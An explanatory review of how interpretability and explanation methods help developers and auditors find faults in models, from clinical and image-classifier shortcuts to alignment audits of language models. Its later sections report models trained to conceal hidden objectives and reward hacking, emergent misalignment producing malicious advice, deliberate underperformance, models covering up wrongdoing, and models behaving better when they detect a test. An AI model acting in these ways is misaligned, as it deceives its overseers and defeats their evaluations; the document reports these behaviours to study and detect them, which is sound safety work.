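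*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the researchers were certain the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowers risk. They knew how to remove this pattern, for instance by retraining without the asthma feature, but nobody could read the networks to find out what other dangerous patterns they contained. The project therefore chose logistic regression, a less accurate method that adds up one weighted term per feature. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but a researcher could correct that by changing a single weight.

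Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an inherently interpretable model on data from the same project, covering 14,199 patients. It computes a patient's risk score as

score = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Here β₀ is a baseline. Each fⱼ is a curve showing how many points one feature, such as age, adds or subtracts at each value, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features. Every extra point multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. The model has 46 single-feature terms and 10 pair terms, few enough for a developer to inspect them all. It ranked a patient who died above one who survived 85.7% of the time, against 84.9% for the best black-box model in the comparison.

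In Caruana and colleagues' model, the asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. A developer can delete the term or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk, and she knows exactly how the predictions will change because the term is part of the model's own calculation. Caruana and colleagues also found questionable terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the 1990s study had missed. They suspect that these patients also received earlier and more aggressive care. The heart rate curve had an odd shape, which led them to discover that the data contained no rates between 40 and 120 beats per minute, apparently because whoever compiled the data had entered normal rates as zero.

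Studying the model's errors would probably not have exposed the asthma problem. The test patients had received the same intensive care as the training patients, so a prediction of low risk for asthmatics was usually correct. That prediction becomes a fault only when a hospital uses it to decide on treatment. As Caruana (2022) notes in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, the unrepaired model is a good one for a health insurer.

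### A source tag on horse photographs

The second well-known case involved a post hoc method. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two image classifiers on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network and the other an older type of classifier based on Fisher vectors, which summarize the statistics of small image patches. Both recognized horses very accurately. The researchers explained the classifiers' predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that works backwards through a model and divides its output among the pixels.

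The heat maps highlighted the horse and its rider for the neural network, but for the older classifier they highlighted the lower left corner of some photographs, where a tag named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, which nobody had noticed before.

The researchers then cut the tag out of horse photographs. The older classifier's score for "horse" fell sharply, while the neural network's hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". These tests measure the classifier's output directly, so they don't depend on the heat map being accurate. The natural fix is to remove the tags from the training photographs and retrain the classifier.

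A test on photographs from the same collection could not reveal this fault, because those photographs carried the same tags. Photographs from elsewhere would have shown that the classifier was bad at recognizing horses, but not why.

### Markings on COVID-19 X-rays

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020; journal version 2021) investigated a suspected flaw in the training data of COVID-19 detectors. Many developers had taken their positive X-rays from one source and their negative X-rays from another. Any consistent difference between the sources, such as the style of lettering, then separates positives from negatives perfectly. DeGrave and his co-authors trained models in the same way, using 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative images from a single American hospital. The models performed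 very well on new images from these sources but lost half of their performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

Tests on outside images had therefore revealed the fault before anyone looked at an explanation. Saliency maps then suggested possible causes. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also arrows, the edges of the image and the letters that radiographers use to mark left and right. The researchers also trained networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative, a form of counterfactual explanation. These networks changed the lungs, and often the markers and borders too.

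To confirm the suspicion that the networks relied on the X-rays' left–right markers, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between positive and negative images. Markers typical of positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and those typical of negative images lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. The networks had no separate "marker" term to delete, so the proposed fix was to collect better data and train models on more clinically useful labels, such as how much evidence of disease the X-ray shows.

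### What case reports leave out

Researchers seldom publish a search that found nothing, so case reports can't show how often explanations miss a fault. A few failed searches are known because someone later found the fault. The rule-based system that exposed the asthma pattern in the 1990s had learned no rules about chest pain or heart disease, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a 2017 conference abstract. People reading the system's rules could have corrected the one about asthma and concluded that the data held no other misleading patterns.

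Lapuschkin and colleagues inspected heat maps for all 20 classes in the photograph collection by hand and noticed nothing wrong with how the neural network recognized aeroplanes. This was the same network that had looked sound on horses. They then used an algorithm to group similar heat maps and found that, for some aeroplane photographs, the network was using the padding, a border that software adds to make every image square. The padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue, and changing it strongly affected the network's output.

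A plausible heat map can also mislead developers into ending their search for faults too early. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes a COVID-19 classifier by Bassi and Attux whose heat maps marked areas that radiologists also consider important. But further experiments showed the effects of biased data.

Case reports also rarely compare explanations with easier ways of finding the same fault. Lapuschkin and colleagues describe a network that scored better than humans at a pinball video game. The heat maps did not highlight the flippers, so the researchers watched the games and saw the network nudging the table to roll the ball over a scoring switch again and again. They could have found this without heat maps by watching a game.

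For X-rays, the easiest check is to test the model at another hospital, but this can miss shortcuts that work at both hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognize a patient's sex in X-rays from both of their datasets. If more men than women have the disease in both datasets, a model can score well by recognizing men. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for using such models in clinics. Their evidence supports having developers investigate the models, which is different from showing heat maps to doctors.

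Developers can also examine the data without explaining any model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used networks that each detect one property of an image, such as its sharpness, and checked whether that property alone could separate positive from negative X-rays. In one popular COVID-19 collection, either sharpness or contrast was enough. This would be hard to see on a heat map, because the whole image is sharp or blurred. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes software that checks X-ray collections for problems before anyone trains a model on them. Neither approach would have caught the asthma pattern, which was not an error in the data.

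### Tests with planted faults

When researchers plant a fault themselves, they know what a good explanation should reveal. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested 15 feature attribution methods this way, using several kinds of fault. In one test, they pasted every bird in the training images onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network learned the backgrounds so well that it was right 97% of the time on pictures with no animal in them.

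The heat maps reflected the network's reliance on backgrounds. The researchers compared them with the map that a network relying on backgrounds should produce. On a scale where 1 means identical, the heat-map methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98. That map was a lenient target because they had built it partly from heat maps of the empty backgrounds. Against a stricter target that marked the whole background, most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.1.

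In another test, the researchers gave 10% of the training images the wrong label. The heat map for an image looked much the same whether the network had learned it with the right label or the wrong one, with similarities between 0.73 and 0.99. A heat map shows where in an image the network found its evidence, and a dog labelled "bird" is still in the same part of the picture. Some methods' heat maps also barely changed when the researchers scrambled the network's upper layers, as in the randomization tests of saliency maps.

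The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw photographs, the model's predictions and heat maps from one of three methods, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. Across the three methods, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model and 2, 2 and 3 for a model that relied on backgrounds. Most testers of the second model noticed that the heat maps did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended it anyway. Testers rejected the other faulty models more firmly, mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong. Every tester saw heat maps, so the experiment can't show how much the maps helped beyond the predictions alone.

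The fault is also fairly easy to guess when the dogs are photographed against a bamboo forest. In a follow-up study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations can reveal a fault that the developer has no reason to expect. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, after adding a misleading signal (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the images of one class. They counted a network as faulty if adding the signal to other images made it assign more than 85% of them to that class.

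Heat maps for the faulty networks highlighted the tag when an image contained it. But heat maps for sound networks often did too, so a highlighted tag did not prove that a network relied on it. When an image contained no tag, the heat maps did not reveal the fault, since they can only highlight what is in the picture. None of the heat-map methods reliably exposed a network's reliance on the blur, even on images that contained it.

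Next, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale. The researchers warned a randomly chosen group about possible misleading signals. Some participants saw no explanation, and others saw one of three types: heat maps, a list of the training images that most influenced a prediction, or TCAV, a method that scores how much a prediction depends on a concept the user has named, such as "hospital tag". The table gives the median ratings.

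| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation worked without a warning, because a median rating of 3 is not a rejection. This is a little harsh. Participants given neither a warning nor an explanation rated the faulty model as highly as the sound one, while those given only heat maps or TCAV rated it a point lower. But a 3 would probably not stop a release. Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model, and TCAV requires someone to name the suspicious concept beforehand.

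*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful. According to its subtitle, some post hoc explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations, and the paper proposes a score for comparing types of explanation on this task. Some results in the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues are consistent with this. On hand X-rays without the tag, three of the four heat-map methods gave maps for faulty and sound networks that were only weakly similar (0.35 to 0.39), so the fault had changed the maps. In practice, though, a developer with a faulty network usually has no sound version to compare it with.

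More faithful methods might do better. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) tested several methods on a model with a known spurious correlation, and found that a method that scored better on its faithfulness tests also showed more promise for exposing the correlation. However, better heat maps may not lead to better decisions. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, a workshop paper from the 2023 NeurIPS machine learning conference, asked participants to choose between models and to predict how a model would respond to a changed image. They were given either heat maps from two standard methods or an artificial "oracle" map, which the researchers had designed to be easy to understand and to point strongly to the right answer.

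None of the maps, including the oracle map, significantly improved performance on either task. The study may have missed a small benefit, but its result suggests that low fidelity is only part of the problem. Participants with maps described the models more accurately, so they had learned something about them, but they did not make better choices. Similarly, the quality testers in the 2020 experiment noticed that the heat maps looked wrong but still recommended the model.

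### Data scientists using everyday tools

Most participants in these studies were not professional developers working with their usual tools. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori, Caruana and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed another 197. They gave each of the 11 a dataset based on the 1994 US census, a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and a tutorial on an explanation tool. Six used an interpretable model made of curves, like Caruana's pneumonia model, and five used SHAP on a black-box model.

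The researchers had planted problems that data scientists had described in interviews. For example, the researchers replaced the age of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age in the data, which made the predictions jump at 38. Only four of the 11 participants noticed, although one question asked about the relationship between age and income. Three noticed that two features contained the same information about education. Only one noticed that the data listed federal employees under three different names, which a count of the categories would have shown. Ten realized that a model trained on data from 1994 might not work today, but they could probably have realized this without an explanation tool.

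Few participants could correctly describe what the tools' graphs showed. Participants also trusted the tools too much, partly because the tools were publicly available and produced graphs. Many leaned towards deploying a model despite noticing something suspicious about it, even when Kaur and colleagues showed them manipulated explanations that made no sense. More experienced data scientists did this less often. Since everyone had a tool, the study can't show whether participants would have found fewer problems without one. But the results show that Caruana's success with such curves doesn't automatically carry over to other people, even those who build models for a living.

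A smaller test from April 2025 had a similar result. Weber (2025), in *Explainability for Embedding AI*, asked 21 people to check a model of Californian house prices using LIME and SHAP. Two thirds were computer science students, and the rest were software developers, data scientists and researchers. Weber had altered the income figures for a quarter of the more expensive entries and swapped the labels for longitude and number of households. Two participants found one of the faults with SHAP, and one found a fault with LIME. On average, participants still reported high confidence in the model and said they understood it well. Like Kaur's observations, the test had no group without explanations, and it included too few professionals to show much about what experienced developers can do.

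*Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) cites 2015 work by Kulesza and colleagues as evidence that people can debug a model better when they correctly understand how it behaves.

### Where the developer's advantage holds and where it fails

Developers are more likely than end-users to benefit from an imperfect explanation, partly because they can examine many cases. The source tag appeared on about a fifth of the horse photographs, so a developer who looks at n randomly chosen horse photographs will miss it with probability 0.8ⁿ, which is 33% for five photographs and about 1% for twenty. If only one photograph in a hundred had the tag, she would need to look at about 300 for a 95% chance of seeing it. People rarely study 300 heat maps with care, so an algorithm that groups them can find faults that manual inspection misses. The developer still has to recognize the tag as a problem.

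A developer can also test what an explanation suggests. If she suspects that a model relies on a hospital tag, she can compute heat maps for images that contain the tag and for the class it accompanies, as Adebayo and colleagues advise. A better test is to paste the tag onto other images and see whether the predictions change, which a doctor with a single patient can't do.

Developers gain this advantage only if they already suspect a fault, and the 2022 experiment suggests that explanations seldom lead them to suspect one. DeGrave and his co-authors already suspected the training data before they computed any heat maps. Weber raises the possibility that experienced developers mainly use explanations to support suspicions they already have, and warns against doing so. This is risky because heat maps often highlight a visible tag even when the network ignores it. A developer who skips the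 follow-up test could spend weeks trying to fix a fault the model doesn't have while the actual one remains.

Finally, a developer can change the model or stop its release. With an inherently interpretable model, she can edit the faulty term directly. With a neural network, she usually has to change the data and retrain, and the new model may learn another shortcut, as the classifier of religious and atheist posts did when it switched from message headers to the names of frequent posters. She also has to be willing to act on what she finds. Many of the data scientists in Kaur's study had seen reasons for doubt and still favoured deployment. The pneumonia researchers of the 1990s, however, gave up their most accurate model because it might contain faults that nobody had yet found.

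## Developers auditing language models

A language model can have a fault that its developers would not find by studying one output at a time. For example, a chatbot might flatter every user, or favour one country's interests only when someone asks about foreign policy. A feature attribution can show which words in a message most influenced the reply. In an alignment audit, developers investigate more broadly whether training has given the model a tendency that nobody intended and that the model's answers don't reveal when they ask about it.

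The auditor can question the model and, if she works for the company that built it, search its training data. She can also use methods from interpretability research to look for evidence in the model's internal computation.

### Reading and changing a model's internal state

At each layer, a language model represents every word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers called activations. A single number seldom has a clear meaning, so researchers look for directions, which are patterns across the whole list that grow stronger when a particular concept, such as sarcasm, occurs in the text. They call these directions features, but unlike the input features in a patient's record, they do not start out with names.

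A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that searches for such directions without being told which concepts to look for. As *BLOCK-EM* (2026) sets out, it converts the model's activations into a set of feature strengths and then tries to rebuild the activations from them:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ.

Here h is the list of activations, each d is a direction, or feature, that the autoencoder has learned, and each z is the strength of that feature in the current text. Training favours accurate reconstructions in which most strengths are zero. For the word "great" in "Oh great, another meeting", the autoencoder might give one feature a high strength, another a lower strength and nearly all the rest zero. Researchers then read the texts in which a feature is strongest, or have another language model read them, and label the feature, for example as "sarcasm".

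The label is only a hypothesis, and steering is a way to test it. A researcher adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations while the model is running:

h′ = h + α·dₖ.

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative α weakens it. If strengthening the feature makes the replies sarcastic and weakening it makes them sincere, the feature affects whether the model replies sarcastically. Unlike a feature attribution, this procedure identifies a possible cause inside the model and then changes it. It resembles the test in which Lapuschkin and his colleagues pasted the source tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari.

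### Audits with a planted fault

In 2025 Anthropic researchers tested whether auditors could find an objective that a model had been deliberately trained to pursue and conceal. In their paper, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, the objective was reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the way training scores a model's answers. Four teams searched for the objective without knowing what it was. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which later built on the experiment, reports that three of them found it.

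The techniques in the 2025 paper included sparse autoencoders and some methods that use only the model's text. In one of these, the auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can reveal things it has been trained to leave out of its replies. Semantic search, which finds passages in the training data with a given meaning, also did well. Sam Marks, the paper's first author, wrote afterwards that training data was easier to understand without interpretability than his group had realized. He took this as a sign that there are fewer tasks on which interpretability beats simpler methods.

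The experiment shows that an audit can uncover a concealed objective. Four teams are too few to show how much each tool contributed, and nobody can repeat the game with the same people once they know the answer. Questioning a model isn't always enough. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another 2025 game, in which auditors who could only exchange text with the models failed to identify those deliberately underperforming.

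Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, tested sparse autoencoder features in a much simpler audit. They trained two models on online comments, one with toxic comments in its training data and one without. The auditor saw an input and up to five of the most important features, and had to judge whether the model had been trained on toxic comments. The table gives the change in the auditor's accuracy compared with seeing no features.

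| Features shown | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0 | −1 to 1 |
| Top 2 | 0 | −1 to 7 |
| Top 3 | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Top 4 | 3 | 2 to 4 |
| Top 5 | 4 | 3 to 5 |

With five features, the auditor therefore gave about four more correct verdicts in every hundred. The paper proposes a general way to value explanations by the decisions they improve, and also estimates how well an ideal reasoner could do with the same features. The ideal reasoner's estimated performance stopped rising at three features, which already contained nearly all the useful information in the case. The actual auditor performed well below that level, and so failed to use most of the useful information in the features.

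However, Guo and her co-authors used a language model, Qwen3-14B, to simulate a human auditor's judgments. The small gains are evidence about how that model uses features, and a professional auditor might do better or worse.

### From diagnosis to repair

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied a fault that researchers had not planted directly. Others had found that further training on a narrow task, writing insecure code, could make GPT-4o give malicious answers to unrelated questions, and they called this effect emergent misalignment. The OpenAI team reproduced it by training the model on bad advice in several fields. After training on incorrect car maintenance advice, for example, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money with suggestions that included robbing a bank.

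The researchers looked for the cause in four steps:

1. They ran the model on 44 test questions before and after the harmful training, and used a sparse autoencoder to measure how much each of 2.1 million features had changed.
2. They selected the 1,000 features that had strengthened most.
3. They steered the model with each of these and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misaligned behaviour, limiting the strength so that no more than 10% of the answers became incoherent.
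4. They read the texts that activated these ten features most strongly.

The feature with the greatest effect responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers labelled it "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the retrained models. Several of the other nine features responded to sarcasm, including long passages of satirical bad advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to imitate morally questionable characters from its original training data. In their account, training on bad advice strengthens this imitation because such characters give bad advice, and the model then adopts their other habits too.

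The toxic persona feature may also give early warning of misalignment. It was already noticeably stronger when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. The test detected misalignment only when bad examples made up 25% of the health advice data or 75% of the code data. The feature was also stronger in a model trained to cheat on programming problems, which scored 0% on the same test but was more deceptive in other ways.

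The researchers repaired the model trained on insecure code by training it further on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. Using the same number of examples of good health advice instead reduced it to 0.5%. Neither repair used the feature, so a developer who had noticed the malicious answers could have tried them without looking inside the model. Another repair, steering the feature downwards, does depend on the diagnosis. *BLOCK-EM* proposes blocking features of this kind to prevent the misalignment.

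Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a relatively easy audit. They already knew about the misbehaviour, had questions that reliably produced it, and could compare the model before and after brief training. When they selected features by how much they changed on the training data instead of the test questions, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. But they had used the test questions to establish that these features mattered, and an auditor looking for an unknown fault would not have such questions.

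Later work supports the main finding. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports finding a persona direction before any harmful training, and comparing the effects of intervening on it with those of intervening on matched random directions. This comparison matters because a strong enough push in almost any direction might disrupt a model. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that harmful training strengthened features for manipulation, sarcasm and role play in several other models. But most of the features with the largest changes had no apparent connection with misalignment, and concerned things such as the structure of prompts and conversations. An auditor would have to decide which features were worth testing, and only about 30 per model seemed promising enough.

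### When a simpler detector works better

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had also done a lot of work on sparse autoencoders, and in 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported a comparison between these and linear probes, a method that needs less computation. They tested how well each detected harmful requests, including requests disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. A linear probe can detect such requests but does not explain anything. It computes a weighted sum of the model's activations, using weights learned from labelled examples of harmful and harmless requests.

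The linear probes were almost perfect, even on kinds of jailbreak that were absent from their training data. A detector based on a single autoencoder feature could not fit its training examples. One based on about 20 features fitted them, but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half of the gap. Linear probes also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations than on the originals, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded some relevant information.

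Smith and colleagues lowered the priority of fundamental research on sparse autoencoders but kept the autoencoders as a tool. They had found the features useful for showing that the harmful and harmless requests in their data also differed in formatting, such as whether a request ended in a bracket. The team corrected this fault, which is similar to the source tag on the horse photographs, before running the comparison. They thought they could probably have found it by other means, given more time. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, likewise found that simple methods could match autoencoders at identifying misleading correlations. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes how the researchers were repeatedly "tricked" by promising results until they compared them with a strong simple method.

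Marks objected that the detection task was a poor test of whether autoencoders capture a model's concepts, because even a perfect list of concepts might not produce a better detector than a probe. This is a fair objection to using the result to measure fidelity, but a developer who needs to detect harmful requests should still choose the probe.

A probe requires labelled examples of the fault, so it can't help an auditor who doesn't yet know what the fault is. Smith and colleagues accept that autoencoders may be useful for exploring puzzling behaviour. Marks sees a different use for them, in removing an influence that developers know about but can't isolate with labelled data. His group had used autoencoder features to remove the influence of gender from a classifier of short biographies. But deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, so the example was weaker evidence for interpretability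 than he had thought.

### Internal tools compared with questioning

By 2026 researchers were using AI agents as auditors, which let them repeat the same audit with different tools. *AuditBench* contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the behaviours into the models using either documents describing them or sample conversations, then trained the models not to disclose them. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

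The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The best tools also worked only with text, but used a second language model to write many varied prompts. The success rate was 58.0% when these prompts were passages for the audited model to continue, 53.2% when they had it write a user's message, and 51.6% when they supplied the first words of its own reply.

Internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% with conversation alone to 46.9% on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, they lowered the rate by three or four points. The text-based tools also lost most of their advantage on the hardest models, where no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points. Auditors therefore can't assume that questioning will work just because it usually beats the internal tools.

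Some models in *AuditBench* express scepticism about AI regulation, but only when a conversation turns to specific legislation. For one such model, the auditor found this behaviour in one run out of 16 by conversation and in eight with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's features for AI governance and criticism of government prompted the auditor to ask about AI policy. With two of the text-based tools, however, the auditor found the behaviour in 15 runs.

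Questioning works less well when a model gives false reasons for its decisions. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 720 small models trained to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten pieces of information. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of those pieces. Some models learned to state their true reasons, some learned to state false ones, and the rest had no training in giving reasons. An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions, plus the output of at most one tool, and predicted the model's other decisions. The table shows the auditor's accuracy, with a margin of error of about two points for each figure.

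| What the auditor had besides ten decisions | Model trained to give true reasons | Model not trained to give reasons | Model trained to give false reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

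Relevance patching, a gradient-based feature attribution, was the best tool whenever the model's own reasons were missing or false, although it added less than five points. Circuit tracing, which tries to map the steps of the computation, did not help. Attribution suited this task because the auditor needed to know which inputs affected the decision, though the proofs about attributions show that they can mislead. The models were small and their rules artificially tidy, so the experiment is better evidence about which tools fail in easy conditions than about how well any tool would work in a real audit.

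Both benchmarks use models with planted behaviours, which may be unusually easy to audit because brief training on a narrow behaviour can leave traces that are easy to read. Some test models are also easier to question than others. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.79 between how readily test models stated their planted bias and how often an auditor found it without internal tools.

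Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for strange behaviours that arose in real conversations rather than planted ones. In one conversation, the language model Gemma misread code containing a function with inputs named "max" and "min", giving the wrong range of results in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b" in the prompt and ran the model again, it made the mistake once in 30 attempts, which showed that the names had caused the error. A full investigation, with 5 to 15 such experiments, cost one or two dollars.

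They then tested whether tools that examine a model's internals help predict the results of these edits. An AI predictor read a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, then estimated whether the behaviour would change. Some predictors could also use a sparse autoencoder or one of two tools that describe activations in ordinary language. None of the three tools improved the predictions, and this held for predictor models from three companies. Karvonen had helped to develop one of the tools, so the researchers probably didn't set out to show that it would fail. They excluded steering because intervening on the model could have revealed the answer directly. The test also started with a known behaviour, so it can't show whether the tools help an auditor notice one.

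On this evidence, an auditor should start with varied, automated questioning and edits to the prompt, and search the training data if she has it. Tools that examine the model's internals are worth adding when a model may be concealing something, but no single tool has helped reliably across these tests.

### What developers report before release

Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about new models, describe using interpretability in assessments before release, though all of this evidence is self-reported. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it had "experimented with" several methods, including sparse autoencoder features, as practical tools for investigating Claude Opus 4.6. Its *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) includes analyses of internal representations behind destructive actions and of cases in which the model covered up wrongdoing. It also describes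 large-scale monitoring of activations in transcripts from training. The assessment also relied on many other forms of evidence, including reports from pilot users and automated behavioural tests.

A model may behave well in a safety test because it has detected signs that it is being tested. Asking the model is an unreliable way to find out, since it may not mention this. Both the Mythos card and the 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describe how Anthropic instead inhibited internal representations associated with being evaluated and reran tests. In the 2025 card, these included scenarios designed to tempt the model into misbehaving.

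If a model behaves worse after such an intervention, its earlier good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it will behave with users. If its behaviour doesn't change, the developer can be somewhat more confident, provided the intervention removed what she intended. It might have left other signs of a test in place, or impaired the model in some unrelated way.

### How an account of the internals can mislead an auditor

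Even when a feature shows that a model represents a concept, the concept may not affect the model's decision. Zhong and colleagues found that scores from sparse autoencoders were no better than chance at separating the information a model's rule used from the information it ignored. An auditor of a lending model might see a strongly active feature for the applicant's nationality and conclude that the model discriminates, when the feature is active only because the application mentions nationality. Heat maps can mislead developers in the same way by highlighting a hospital tag that the network doesn't rely on.

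Descriptions in ordinary language are easier to read but do not solve this problem. Karvonen and colleagues examined one tool's descriptions in cases where an edit had changed the behaviour. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited concept and the behaviour, but explicitly stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases, so the predictor had to guess the connection. The tools' output changed its predictions, but the cases where the output helped were offset by others where it left out the relevant information or pointed to the wrong answer.

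Steering can also produce false evidence. In *AuditBench*, one tool steered models towards honesty, but the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have. The auditor followed these false leads instead of asking more productive questions, and its success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%. Text-based evidence can also distract an auditor. When given summaries of conversations from an automated testing program, the auditor relied on them and asked fewer questions of its own, which lowered its success rate to 30.9%.

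A false lead matters less if the auditor tests it, which she can do by questioning the model, editing the prompt or steering again. A missing feature is more dangerous. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. Real models may differ from this artificial case, but Smith's probes also indicate that autoencoders lose information. If an auditor approves a model's release because she found no feature for deception, she is wrongly assuming that the autoencoder would have found one if the model had it.

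## Experiments with lay participants

Someone who uses an AI price estimate to decide what to offer for an apartment can't investigate the model as an auditor would. Researchers who study such users often recruit lay participants online and give them tasks that need no special training, such as judging whether a review is favourable.

### A transparent model and an apartment with three bathrooms

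Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people make better use of a model when they can see how it works. Their experiments had 3,800 participants in total, and they registered their plans in advance, so they could not adjust their hypotheses to fit the results. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model that used either two features or eight. Some participants saw the model's calculation, and others saw only a black box. Both versions made the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from what participants could see. The two-feature model was

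price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

One experiment used an inherently interpretable model, so the explanation was perfectly faithful. People who saw a clear model with few features were better than people who saw a black box at predicting the model's output for a new apartment, but they did not follow its advice more closely.

Participants who saw the model's workings were also worse at catching and correcting its large mistakes, even though anyone who reads the formula can work out why those estimates are too high. The model overvalues apartments that have many bathrooms for their size. For a test apartment with three bathrooms in 726 square feet, the formula adds $1,050,000 for the bathrooms alone and predicts $1,516,000, the figure given in the 2018 version of the paper. For another, with two bathrooms in 750 square feet, it predicts $1,190,000, but the actual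 price was $649,000. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload, in which people who are busy with the model's numbers may overlook how odd the apartment is.

The participants still gained from having a model. In one comparison, people without a model were off by $331,000 on average and people with one by $232,000 (later summarized in Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*). The model alone was off by $200,000, so participants would have done better to copy its answer every time.

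### Explanations that persuade whether the advice is right or wrong

Bansal and colleagues noticed that in several studies in which explanations seemed to improve decisions, the model alone was more accurate than people, with or without its help. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, people with the model's help 75%, and the model alone 87%. When a model is this much more accurate than its users, an explanation that only makes them more likely to follow its advice will still raise their accuracy.

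The researchers therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people are. Some participants judged whether each of 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews was positive or negative. Others answered 20 questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. The researchers recruited 1,626 people, and about 100 completed each version of each task. For each task, one group worked alone, another saw the AI's answer and a confidence score, and the remaining groups also saw an explanation.

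For the reviews, the explanation was highlighted text, either the words that LIME had identified as most influential or a phrase that one of the researchers had picked as convincing. For the LSAT, it was an argument of one or two sentences, which a researcher had adapted from a preparation book or written in the same style. Participants learned after each answer whether they were right. On the reviews, they could earn the largest bonuses only by beating the AI, so copying it was not the best strategy.

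On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%, which is complementary performance because they did better than either alone. Those who also saw highlights explaining the AI's answer reached 88%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the other two tasks, people with the AI also did better than either alone, and adding explanations to the confidence score did not significantly improve accuracy.

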